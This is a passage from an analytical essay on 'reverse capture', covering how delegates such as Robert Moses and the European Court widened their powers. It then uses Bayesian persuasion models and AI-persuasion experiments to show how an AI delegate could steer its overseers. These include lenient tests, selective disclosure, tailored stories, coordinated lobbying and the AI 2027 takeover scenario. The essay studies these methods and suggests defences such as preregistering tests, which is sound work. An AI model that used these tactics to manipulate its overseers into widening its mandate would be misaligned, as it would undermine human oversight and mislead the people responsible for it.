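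The Court also announced its principles in cases where they required nothing of governments. In *Costa* it declared European law supreme but found that the Italian electricity law in question did not violate it, so Italy had nothing to disobey. By contrast, a 1966 ruling led to hundreds of thousands of claims for refunds of a German turnover tax. The German finance ministry told customs officials and tax courts to ignore the ruling, but the tax courts refused. Government lawyers then persuaded the European Court that a different treaty article applied, under which taxpayers could not sue. Germany kept the money, but the doctrine survived and bound Germany and other states in later cases.

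Scholars disagree about why governments put up with this. In *Europe Before the Court*, Burley and Mattli (1993) argued that law acts as both a mask and a shield for political decisions. It masks them because judges present them as technical legal conclusions. It shields them because a government that respects the courts can only answer with legal arguments, which the judges then assess. Critics replied that Burley and Mattli offered little evidence beyond the Court's own doctrine. Alter puts more weight on timing. Politicians facing elections cared about how a ruling would hurt them now, while the judges were building precedents for later.

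In *The European Court of Justice, National Governments, and Legal Integration*, Garrett, Kelemen and Schulz describe a rival view, that governments supported the Court's activism where it occurred because they gained from a trade system with enforceable rules. In their model, the Court decides whether to rule against a government, the government complies or resists, and the other governments decide whether to back it. A government would rather comply than defy the Court alone. The Court can therefore rule against a government that would have to resist alone, but should hold back when the others would support it. The model's predictions held up well in disputes over farm imports, equal pensions and compensation for breaches of European law, though Garrett and colleagues don't claim to have proved them.

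The main question is whether governments that did nothing had consented. Alter thinks they had not, because changing the treaty required the agreement of every government and ratification by every national parliament, so a single satisfied state could protect a doctrine that the others disliked. Charles de Gaulle asked for curbs on the Court in 1968, but the other governments would not reopen the treaty. They also refused later proposals to write supremacy into the treaty, which suggests they did not welcome the doctrine. Alter's account seems to explain the founding rulings better, since governments opposed them at the time. Garrett and colleagues' model is more useful for predicting when the Court will confront a government.

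Governments could still withhold new powers from the Court. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 kept it out of foreign and security policy, and the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 restricted its role in other new areas. During the Amsterdam negotiations, Britain proposed modest limits on the Court's existing powers, but the other states rejected them all. Blauberger and Martinsen (2020), in *The Court of Justice in times of politicisation*, add that governments often comply as narrowly as they can, for instance by applying a ruling only to the person who won the case. They expect the Court to back down when governments and the public both oppose it.

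### Allies and limits

All three delegates knew their subject better than their overseers did and wrote the text that others had to work from, but skill with facts and words was not enough. Wiley's office had been publishing its findings since 1887, yet Congress kept rejecting his bill until he had a coalition behind it. The European Court's doctrines had little practical effect until national judges applied them. The gains lasted because the delegates had support from people their overseers could not command, such as doctors, bankers or judges. An AI delegate would probably need such allies too.

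Mostly circumstance limited these delegates. None of their overseers simply noticed that they had given away too much and took it back. Moses's power ended because of one governor's family connections. Wiley's successors had to persuade juries, and the Court met resistance mainly where it asked for something new. The overseers also benefited from time, because building a coalition or a line of precedent took decades and officials eventually leave. An AI system need not retire and might do the same work much faster.

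### When the public gains

One reply is that some of these expansions were good for the public, whose representatives later approved them. This is most convincing for Wiley, because people wanted safe food and medicine, and the definition used by Wei and colleagues requires capture to harm the public interest. Wiley's motives are disputed, however. Coppin and High, in *The Politics of Purity*, challenge his reputation as a champion of the public and argue that he had secret allies. Moses has defenders too. Ballon and Jackson (2015), in *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, say his reputation has recovered since the 1980s because people fear that New York can no longer complete ambitious projects. Even Caro, who counts 250,000 people evicted for the highways alone, accepts that the city failed to build what it needed both before and after Moses, and declines to say that it would have been better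 off without him. Blauberger and Martinsen note that citizens tend to trust the European Court more than their own governments.

The same methods also work for worse purposes. In Carpenter's account, the US Post Office built a reputation and a broad coalition much as Wiley did, and used them to promote the anti-pornography law of 1873. Under Anthony Comstock, the department became the most feared moral police force the country had known. When President Theodore Roosevelt later tried to use it against his political opponents, postal officials refused. Their independence protected the public in this case, but it also meant that an elected president could not direct them.

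Later approval is also weak evidence when overseers lack the facts or can't easily refuse. New Yorkers admired Moses while his records were closed to them, and European governments could not reverse the Court's doctrines without unanimity. The American drug law of 1938 is a better example of real approval, because Congress by then had three decades of experience with the agency and could have given the new powers to someone else.

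## How a persuader can steer an overseer who reasons correctly

New York's legislators let Robert Moses keep control of his bridges because they misunderstood one sentence. Economists' models of persuasion show that by controlling which evidence an overseer gets, a delegate could steer her even if she understood every document, knew what the delegate wanted and drew the right conclusion from each piece of evidence.

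In these models, an overseer reasons correctly if she follows Bayes' rule. She multiplies her earlier odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### Choosing the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The same numbers work for an AI delegate that runs a benefits programme and asks for the power to stop payments without a human's approval. Its overseer puts the probability that this is safe at 0.3, and she will approve the request if that probability reaches 0.5. The delegate wants approval whether or not the change is safe. It doesn't know whether it is safe, but it chooses the test. It must report the result truthfully, and the overseer knows how the test works and why the delegate chose it.

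With no test, the overseer refuses. A perfect test would lead her to approve 30% of the time. The delegate does best with a lenient test, which a safe extension always passes and an unsafe one passes with probability 3/7. Out of 100 requests, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the requests that pass are safe, so a pass raises her belief that the extension is safe to exactly 0.5, and she approves. She approves 60 requests in 100 although she knows that only 30 are safe, and nobody has told her anything false.

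No other test would win more approvals. The overseer can't expect a test to raise or lower her belief on average, because if she did, she should already have changed her mind. Her beliefs after the test must therefore average out to her prior belief, p, which is 0.3 here. If she approves a share q of requests, and only when her belief is at least t, the approvals alone contribute at least q × t to that average. So q × t can't be more than p, which means that

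q ≤ p / t

With a threshold of 0.5 the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A threshold of 0.9 cuts it to one third. The delegate's best test at each threshold gives these results:

| Belief needed for approval | Chance that an unsafe extension passes | Approvals per 100 requests | Unsafe approvals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3/7 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 1/7 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1/21 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
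| 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 costs the delegate less than half of its approvals but removes almost nine-tenths of the unsafe ones.

At a threshold of 0.5, the lenient test neither helps nor harms the overseer on average. If she refused every request without looking at any evidence, she would be right 70 times in 100. With the test she is also right 70 times, with 40 correct refusals and 30 correct approvals. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, those people are probably not fully rational.

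The overseer could do better by committing in advance to refuse whenever any doubt remained. The delegate would then need a fully informative test to win any approvals. This rule would be hard to keep, because an overseer who thinks 0.5 is enough will want to approve at 0.8. It would also block every safe extension if no available test could remove all doubt.

An overseer's own inspection might help, but its value depends on whether the delegate knows about it when choosing a test. Suppose she can run a check that catches half of the unsafe extension requests and never flags a safe one. If the delegate chooses the lenient test without knowing about the check, the check catches 15 of the 30 unsafe requests that passed, and she is right 85 times in 100. If the delegate knows beforehand, it can choose an even more lenient test that 60 of the 70 unsafe requests pass. The check then catches 30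 of them, but she approves the other 30 along with the 30 safe ones, so she is right 70 times in 100, as she was without it. An overseer should therefore make the delegate commit to its test before it learns what else she will examine.

The delegate's gain also depends on the decision being all or nothing. If the overseer granted discretion in proportion to her belief, she would grant 30% of it with no test and an average of 30% with any test. A delegate that simply wanted as much discretion as possible would then gain nothing by designing the test cleverly.

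All of this assumes the delegate reports its results truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable where outsiders can verify the results or where the law demands it, as when American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. They also prove that a persuader can't do better under any other rules of communication, including rules that let it lie, as long as the listener allows for possible lies and reasons correctly. The 60% limit therefore applies to dishonest delegates too.

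### When silence counts as bad news

A delegate often has the facts already and only has to decide which ones to share. Theory is more encouraging about this case. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) showed that a sceptical buyer learns everything relevant from a seller who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, which appears in Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

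Suppose an auditor has given the delegate a safety grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the delegate can publish it or keep quiet. If the overseer treated silence as an average grade of 3, a delegate with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a delegate with a 3 would publish too. A delegate with a 2 would then publish rather than let the overseer think it might have a 1. Only a delegate with a 1 would keep quiet, so the overseer can infer that a silent delegate has the worst grade.

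This result needs several conditions:

- The overseer can check whatever the delegate reports.
- She knows that the delegate has the information. If the auditor might never have given a grade, silence could be innocent. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect any concealment, and even verify the claim "I have reported everything I know."
- She knows which way the delegate wants to push her. This may be difficult with an AI system whose aims are uncertain.
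- She acts on her suspicion, and refuses when the data are missing.
- Reporting is free, and she has time to take in all of it.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet when a delegate handles a large volume of work. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. If a delegate had 10,000 case files and its overseer had time to read only 50, it would show her the best 50. She would know this and assume that the other 9,950 were no better than the worst one she had read, so she wouldn't be fooled on average. But she would learn much less than from 50 files she had picked at random.

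### Talk that nobody can check

Some of what a delegate tells its overseers will be impossible to verify, such as its own judgment of how much freedom it needs. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how little such talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. Economists call it *cheap talk*, because the speaker can say anything at no cost. In equilibrium, the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

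For example, suppose the right amount of discretion is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the delegate knows the figure. The overseer wants to grant the right amount, but the delegate always wants 10 points more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between what the overseer grants and what that side wants. If the overseer believed the exact figures she was given, the delegate would add 10 to each one, so she can't believe them.

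The delegate can still credibly tell her whether the right figure is below or above 30. She then grants the midpoint of that range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A delegate whose true figure is 30 would like 40, which is 25 points from either grant, so it has no preference between them. Below 30 it prefers the low grant and above 30 the high one, so it has nothing to gain by lying. No finer division would be credible. If the delegate wanted 25 extra points instead of 10, its talk would convey nothing.

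In this model, the overseer considers only what a delegate with these aims would say in each situation, so a superhumanly eloquent delegate would do no better than a clumsy one. Real listeners are unlikely to disregard eloquence so completely.

### Explaining what the overseer has already seen

A delegate can change what an overseer concludes from the facts she already has without offering new ones. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes a persuader who can't alter the data but can offer an interpretation of them. An interpretation specifies how probable the data would be in each possible state of the world. The listener compares the persuader's interpretation with her default one, adopts whichever makes the data more probable given her prior beliefs, and then applies Bayes' rule.

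They prove a limit on how far this can move her:

belief after persuasion ≤ prior belief / probability of the data under her default interpretation

The limit follows from Bayes' rule. Under the new interpretation, her belief that the extension is safe equals her prior, times the probability of the data if it is safe, divided by the overall probability of the data. The probability of the data if the extension is safe can't exceed 1, and the overall probability of the data can't be lower than under her default interpretation, or she would reject the new one.

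Suppose again that the overseer's prior is 0.3 and her threshold is 0.5. The delegate has had a year without serious complaints. The overseer thinks a safe system would have such a year with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.4, so the overall probability of a quiet year is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.52. Her belief that the system is safe rises to 0.24/0.52, about 46%, and she refuses approval. The delegate then argues that a safe system is certain to have a quiet year, whereas an unsafe one has a 31% chance. This view fits the evidence as well as her own, because it also gives a quiet year an overall probability of about 0.52, but it raises her belief to 0.3/0.52, about 58%, and she approves.

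The limit is looser when the listener finds the data surprising. If she had given this record a probability of 0.3 or less, the delegate could in principle have made her certain that the extension was safe. Long, uneven records have such low probabilities. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who assumes that all five had the same chance of success, and who started with no idea what it was, gives the sixth company a 57% chance. The entrepreneur says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three count. This interpretation raises the estimate to 80% and makes the record about five times as probable (8.3% against 1.7%), so the investor accepts it, even though the original view is true in the example. An investor open to any interpretation would go up to 99%. A delegate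 that had failed two audits and then passed three could make the same argument.

More data may therefore fail to protect an overseer. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that data with only one possible reading constrain the persuader, but additional ambiguous data give the persuader more freedom. A listener in this model can also end up worse off on average than if she had heard nothing, unlike the overseer who faced the lenient test.

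New data can expose a bad interpretation. The business book *Good to Great* picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, then explained what had made them great. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that at the time, the idea that these companies had changed explained their returns 8 times better than the idea that they hadn't. Over about the next twenty years, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the idea of a change explained the returns 25% less well than the idea of no change. The book was still a bestseller, and its author argued that a winning formula is no less valid because a company later abandons it.

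A persuader with several listeners does better if it can talk to each of them privately. In another of their examples, a broker wants two investors to buy into a fund that has just had high returns. One thinks there is a 20% chance that the fund is good, the other thinks 40%, and they also interpret past returns differently. The broker can persuade each of them with a separate story, but no single story works on both. If the more pessimistic investor had started at 25%, he would have bought in without hearing any story, but the story that won over the optimist would have put him off. An AI delegate could talk privately with every member of a legislature. If the members told each other what they had heard or insisted on a public statement, the delegate would lose some of this advantage.

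The listener in this model is more naive than the one who faced the lenient test. She uses Bayes' rule correctly, but she doesn't account for the persuader choosing its story after seeing the data, and she can't come up with new stories of her own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also tried a version in which she demands a better fit from persuaders whose interests differ from hers. Their main results held, and her scepticism could backfire by making her less responsive to all data, including good data.

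### One delegate in all three roles

An AI system that ran a public programme might design the tests, hold the data and explain the results. Having all three roles could let it escape limits that would apply if it had only one.

In the lenient test, 40 of the 100 requests fail, and each failure proves that the extension is unsafe. But the overseer gave a failure a probability of only 0.4, so by Schwartzstein and Sunderam's limit the right story could raise her belief in safety to 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The delegate might say that the test penalises caution, so safe systems are the ones that fail it. If the overseer were open to any interpretation, she would approve all 100 requests instead of 60. This is an extreme case. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call such complete openness unrealistic, and most overseers would resist the claim that a failure is evidence of safety.

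A higher threshold wouldn't fully solve the problem. If a test has ten equally likely results, each has a probability of 0.1, well below the prior of 0.3, so an overseer willing to believe any explanation could accept any of them as proof of safety. A better defence is to write down what each result will mean before anyone runs the test. Medical journals similarly require researchers to register a trial before enrolling any patients.

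The models leave out much that matters for reverse capture. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the persuader can't change what the listener wants, so the threshold stays fixed. A real delegate might argue that delay does more harm than mistakes. If it persuaded the overseer to lower her threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, she would approve every request without a test.

These models also assume that both sides start from the same prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops that assumption. The models also require the overseer to have a complete list of the possible states of the world. When an economist applied the model to persuasive AI in *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the objection came up that making such a list would be practically impossible in most cases.

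Most of these models also assume that persuasion takes no effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extended their method to tests that take resources to run, but finding a persuasive message takes work too. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) points out that few models include this work, which depends on the persuader's computing resources, natural or artificial. If AI makes the search easy, delegates may come closer to the theoretical limits than human persuaders usually have.

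The examples here have no rival advocate, and most have a single overseer. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that their method doesn't generalize easily to listeners who care about each other's choices and receive private messages, as legislators generally do. Each example also ends after one decision, so it doesn't cover how winning one extension might help a delegate win the next.

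## How persuasive AI systems are, and how far that could go

Economists' models show what a persuader could achieve with listeners who reason in a particular way, but measuring how much an AI system sways real people requires experiments. In the most demanding tests so far, AI systems changed people's minds in text conversations more than expert human persuaders did. The AI systems' advantage disappeared when researchers slowed them to human speed, and most of the effect on people's opinions faded within months.

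### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, online participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI system, a human persuader or a control conversation about something non-political, and didn't say whether the partner was human. They measured each persuader's effect as the average shift in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points.

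The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with instructions to rely on information. They faced five groups of humans:

| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
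| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters' figure compares them only with the AI systems in their own experiment, while the other figures use an average across experiments. Measured the same way as the coached figure, the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so the improvement looks larger than the table suggests. But the debaters' own gain of one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

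These people were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the ten topics themselves, earned £30 an hour for about eight hours of research, and could win a £1,000 prize. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The typical canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations on the job.

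Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and even the largest, at 9.9 points, was smaller than the AI's 13.9. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various human groups.

Overseers usually know more about their subject than the public does. The AI's lead was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew relatively little.

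The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from voting to extend an agency's powers, but it costs the participant money, unlike moving a slider on a screen.

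### Speed and the number of claims

The elite debaters took roughly 95 seconds to write each message, and their messages averaged about 54 words. The AI systems averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

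Whether the AI's win counts as superhuman persuasion therefore depends on whether "the same conditions" includes equal speed and length. When both were equal, the AI only matched the best humans. In ordinary use, however, AI systems face no such limits unless somebody sets them, much as Athenian courts limited how long a speaker could talk.

Throughput seems to matter because it allows more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much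 they learned from it by almost 12 points each, but lowered their sense of being understood by only about 7.

A correlation across 13 averages can't prove that the claims themselves caused the persuasion, and one comparison doesn't fit the pattern well. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies that they ended up making fewer than five. They still did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12. Good debaters evidently get more out of each claim, or persuade people partly by other means. The data also can't show why making more claims helps. Each claim might add something, a long list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

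An earlier contest suggests that an AI system's advantage is smaller when an opponent can answer it. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21. Raters generally found it clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing or original and no better on evidence. The model's age probably explains part of the difference from the later experiments, but people in those experiments also heard only one side, whereas here a human contested every argument before the raters decided.

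(The title of Roush, Gonier and colleagues' *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) promises more than the results support. Their system won 85% of 20 simulated debates, but the judge was another AI model. Human coaches rated only a handful of its arguments.)

### Facts, true and false

Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at noticing when a persuader got facts wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were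 more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, tested 19 language models on several hundred political issues with more than 42,000 people in Britain. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that a conversation moved people by about 10 points on average, 41% to 52% more than a single fixed message, depending on the model. Bigger models were more persuasive, but training a model further to persuade, or telling it to pack in facts, made more difference than size. These methods also lowered accuracy, which may explain where false claims come from. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the study found that the harder chatbots push, the less accurate their claims become.

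This combination is worrying in an AI delegate because the delegate could mislead people without its developers intending it to. If they rewarded a system for winning its overseers' approval, training could favour making many claims over making careful ones, and the overseers probably wouldn't notice unless they checked the claims. Even an accurate delegate could mislead them, because arguments built on true claims can leave important things out, as AIhub warns in its account of the research.

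Facts also moved voters. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes experiments that randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model supporting one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The American experiment had over 2,000 participants. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), David Rand, one of the researchers, said the effects were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political advertisement.

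The comparison with advertisements supports the conclusion that a conversation with a chatbot moves people more than other messages do in the same sort of setting. The gap between 3.9 points and the near-zero effect that Kalla and Broockman found for human campaigns does not show that AI has solved the problem of persuading voters. Unlike most of the voters in those campaigns, Lin and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part in a study, and they gave their opinions soon after reading one side's case.

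Changing an opinion and getting someone to act on it may also require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers who ran the contest with the debaters, found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Where people said they had learned more, their opinions had shifted more (r = 0.85), but their behaviour had not. Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to act, for instance by signing a petition. The researchers therefore told the AI in the donation experiment to explain what a gift would concretely achieve. An overseer's vote on a mandate is an act, but it also records a judgment about the issue, so it's hard to say which result applies better.

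### What remains after some months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 gave new ratings, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave to the charity.

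The effects on voters also faded, though the loss looks smaller because it was measured over a shorter interval. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the original shift remained after more than a month.

Because the effects of persuasion fade, a delegate that gets only one chance to persuade the public, long before an election, has limited influence. Fading protects overseers much less when the delegate knows the date of the decision, because it can make its case the day before. If the overseers then widen its mandate, the new mandate stays in force after their enthusiasm fades. Undoing it takes another vote, as the governments that disliked the European Court's doctrines found.

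A delegate would also talk to its overseers repeatedly, and there is little evidence on what repeated conversations do. In the simplest case, each new conversation would restore the original shift without adding to it. Regular contact would then keep an overseer some 13 points from where she would otherwise be, if she responded like the participants. The shifts might also build on one another, or she might get tired of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of over 30,000 turns of conversation, should help to answer it. Each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same AI model over four weeks.

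Long contact can also create attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions became 5.8 points more interested in having AI companions in future, and the effect peaked at a moderate setting. Those who felt more distress at parting from the AI also wanted more such company later. These results don't measure changes in political opinion, but Kwak's account of cultural capture would suggest that a legislator who had grown fond of the system she oversaw might find it harder to cut its powers.

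Most of the experiments used text, and AI systems might be more or less persuasive in spoken or face-to-face conversation. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents held live phone conversations with 4,300 Americans about spending on defence or on aid to the poor. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no meaningful difference, according to Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. People shifted more on defence than on aid, and women were more open to changing their minds than men. The experiment tested the effect of the voice's gender, so it doesn't show whether a voice persuades better than text. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. They also point out that humans might do better in a courtroom or a negotiation, where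 standing and rapport matter more.

### The case for a ceiling

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Sceptics think human nature sets a limit that no persuader can greatly exceed.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who holds in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are far less gullible than popular accounts of propaganda suggest. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge the arguments, and keep track of who has been reliable and who has something to gain. Mercier argues that communication would not have lasted among our ancestors if it had regularly harmed listeners. A related argument is that humans have evolved to persuade over a very long time, so AI should find it harder to surpass them at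 persuasion than at mathematics.

The small effects of real campaigns support Mercier, but the finding about false claims doesn't, because participants took in wrong facts about as readily as right ones. However, participants knew nothing about their partner's record or interests and lost nothing by being wrong about British policy, so they lacked some of what Mercier thinks people rely on. An overseer, by contrast, knows that the delegate has a stake in her decision. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that a message came from an AI did not make it less persuasive. More specific warnings may work better. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) refers to research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less when warned at the right moment.

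Another argument for a ceiling is that making models larger now adds little persuasion. *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, an account of the *Science* study, describes the effect of model scale as measurable but very small. This gives overseers limited reassurance, because training aimed at persuasion and a simple instruction to give more facts each increased persuasion more than size did, and developers can use both without building a larger model.

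Diminishing returns on claims might be a better argument for the sceptics. The unrestricted AI made roughly three times as many claims as the slowed one and was about four points more persuasive. If that pattern continued, another four points would take about 110 claims per conversation. At the AI's usual length per claim, that is some 5,700 words, which would take 24 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The whole conversation typically took 14 minutes. A system could write more concisely, but there is a limit to how much a person can read, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold that far.

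Simon stresses attention as a limit on AI persuasion, because he thinks getting people to listen is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is cheaper by that estimate, but not radically so. Figures from the 2026 American midterm campaigns also suggest that getting attention is hard. A partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million AI-assisted texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages.

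Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the world. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems, he reasons, so if they worked as well as the studies suggest, their effects ought to be visible by now. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects chatbots to decide elections. It is weaker if campaigns have made little use of the technology, and Katie Harbath, a political consultant, told CBS News that they still seemed to be very much at the experimental stage.

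Attention limits persuasion less in reverse capture than in an election. The public can ignore a text message, but a legislator on an oversight committee has to read the delegate's reports as part of her job. The delegate also has fewer people to reach, since its mandate can depend on a committee of a dozen, while a campaign may need hundreds of thousands of voters.

### The case against relying on one

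People who expect AI systems to become much more persuasive base much of their case on what a system could do across many conversations, which the experiments did not test. They can hold this view without believing that any single conversation will become irresistible.

Volume is the most obvious of these advantages. A person's reading speed limits what one conversation can contain, but not how many conversations a system can hold at once. A rule that slowed each message to human speed would therefore remove the advantage Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but not the advantage of volume.

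A system might also learn to tailor its persuasion to each listener, though the evidence so far is against this. In the *Science* study, giving the models a participant's political views, age, gender and party made them very little more persuasive. But a delegate that had worked with a legislator for five years would know far more than these basic facts. It would know which arguments had changed her mind before, whom she trusted and what she feared at the next election. No experiment has come close to testing the effect of that kind of knowledge, so the study's result is only weak reassurance.

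A delegate could also coordinate its conversations, whereas each conversation in the experiments stood alone. It could compare thousands of them to see which claims worked and use those on the next listener. It could give two legislators different reasons for the same vote, like the broker in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example. Or it could persuade a legislator's staff and constituents first, so that she heard the same point from several people who seemed to have reached it on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows and trusts. Coordination would get around that limit, because the trusted people would be doing the persuading.

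The last argument is that a slight edge in persuasion is enough. Suppose 101 legislators decide independently, and each is equally likely to vote for or against a wider mandate. The mandate passes half the time. If persuasion raises each member's chance of voting for it from 50% to 55%, it passes about 84% of the time. In a committee of five, the same change raises the chance of passage only to 59%, so small effects on individuals matter more in a large body.

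Real legislatures are less sensitive than this because most members follow their party and few questions are so evenly balanced. A five-point shift on an agreement scale is also not the same as a five-point change in the chance that a member votes a certain way. Still, the calculation shows why a mandate might not be safe even if AI systems can only ever be modestly persuasive. A delegate can wait for a close vote and ask again if it loses, while its opponents have to win every time. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute had equal access to the best systems, the companies that build them could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

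In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a small oversight committee of company and government figures must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may have its own aims. In one of the two endings, they keep using it, and the system's successor wins their trust and uses its skill at persuasion to keep its own rollout going. The scenario isn't evidence that this would happen, but it describes an audience that the experiments have not tested: a few powerful people who depend on the system's advice and hear from it every day.

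## Whether officials and judges can be moved, directly or through the public

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI system can talk officials into widening its own powers. Most participants in experiments on AI persuasion were members of the public giving opinions on matters they had no power to decide, whereas legislators, mayors and judges have to defend their decisions and are used to hearing from people who want something. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed about how effective AI persuasion would be in different settings. The closest evidence comes from people's attempts to influence officials, either in person or through the public.

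### A briefing that worked

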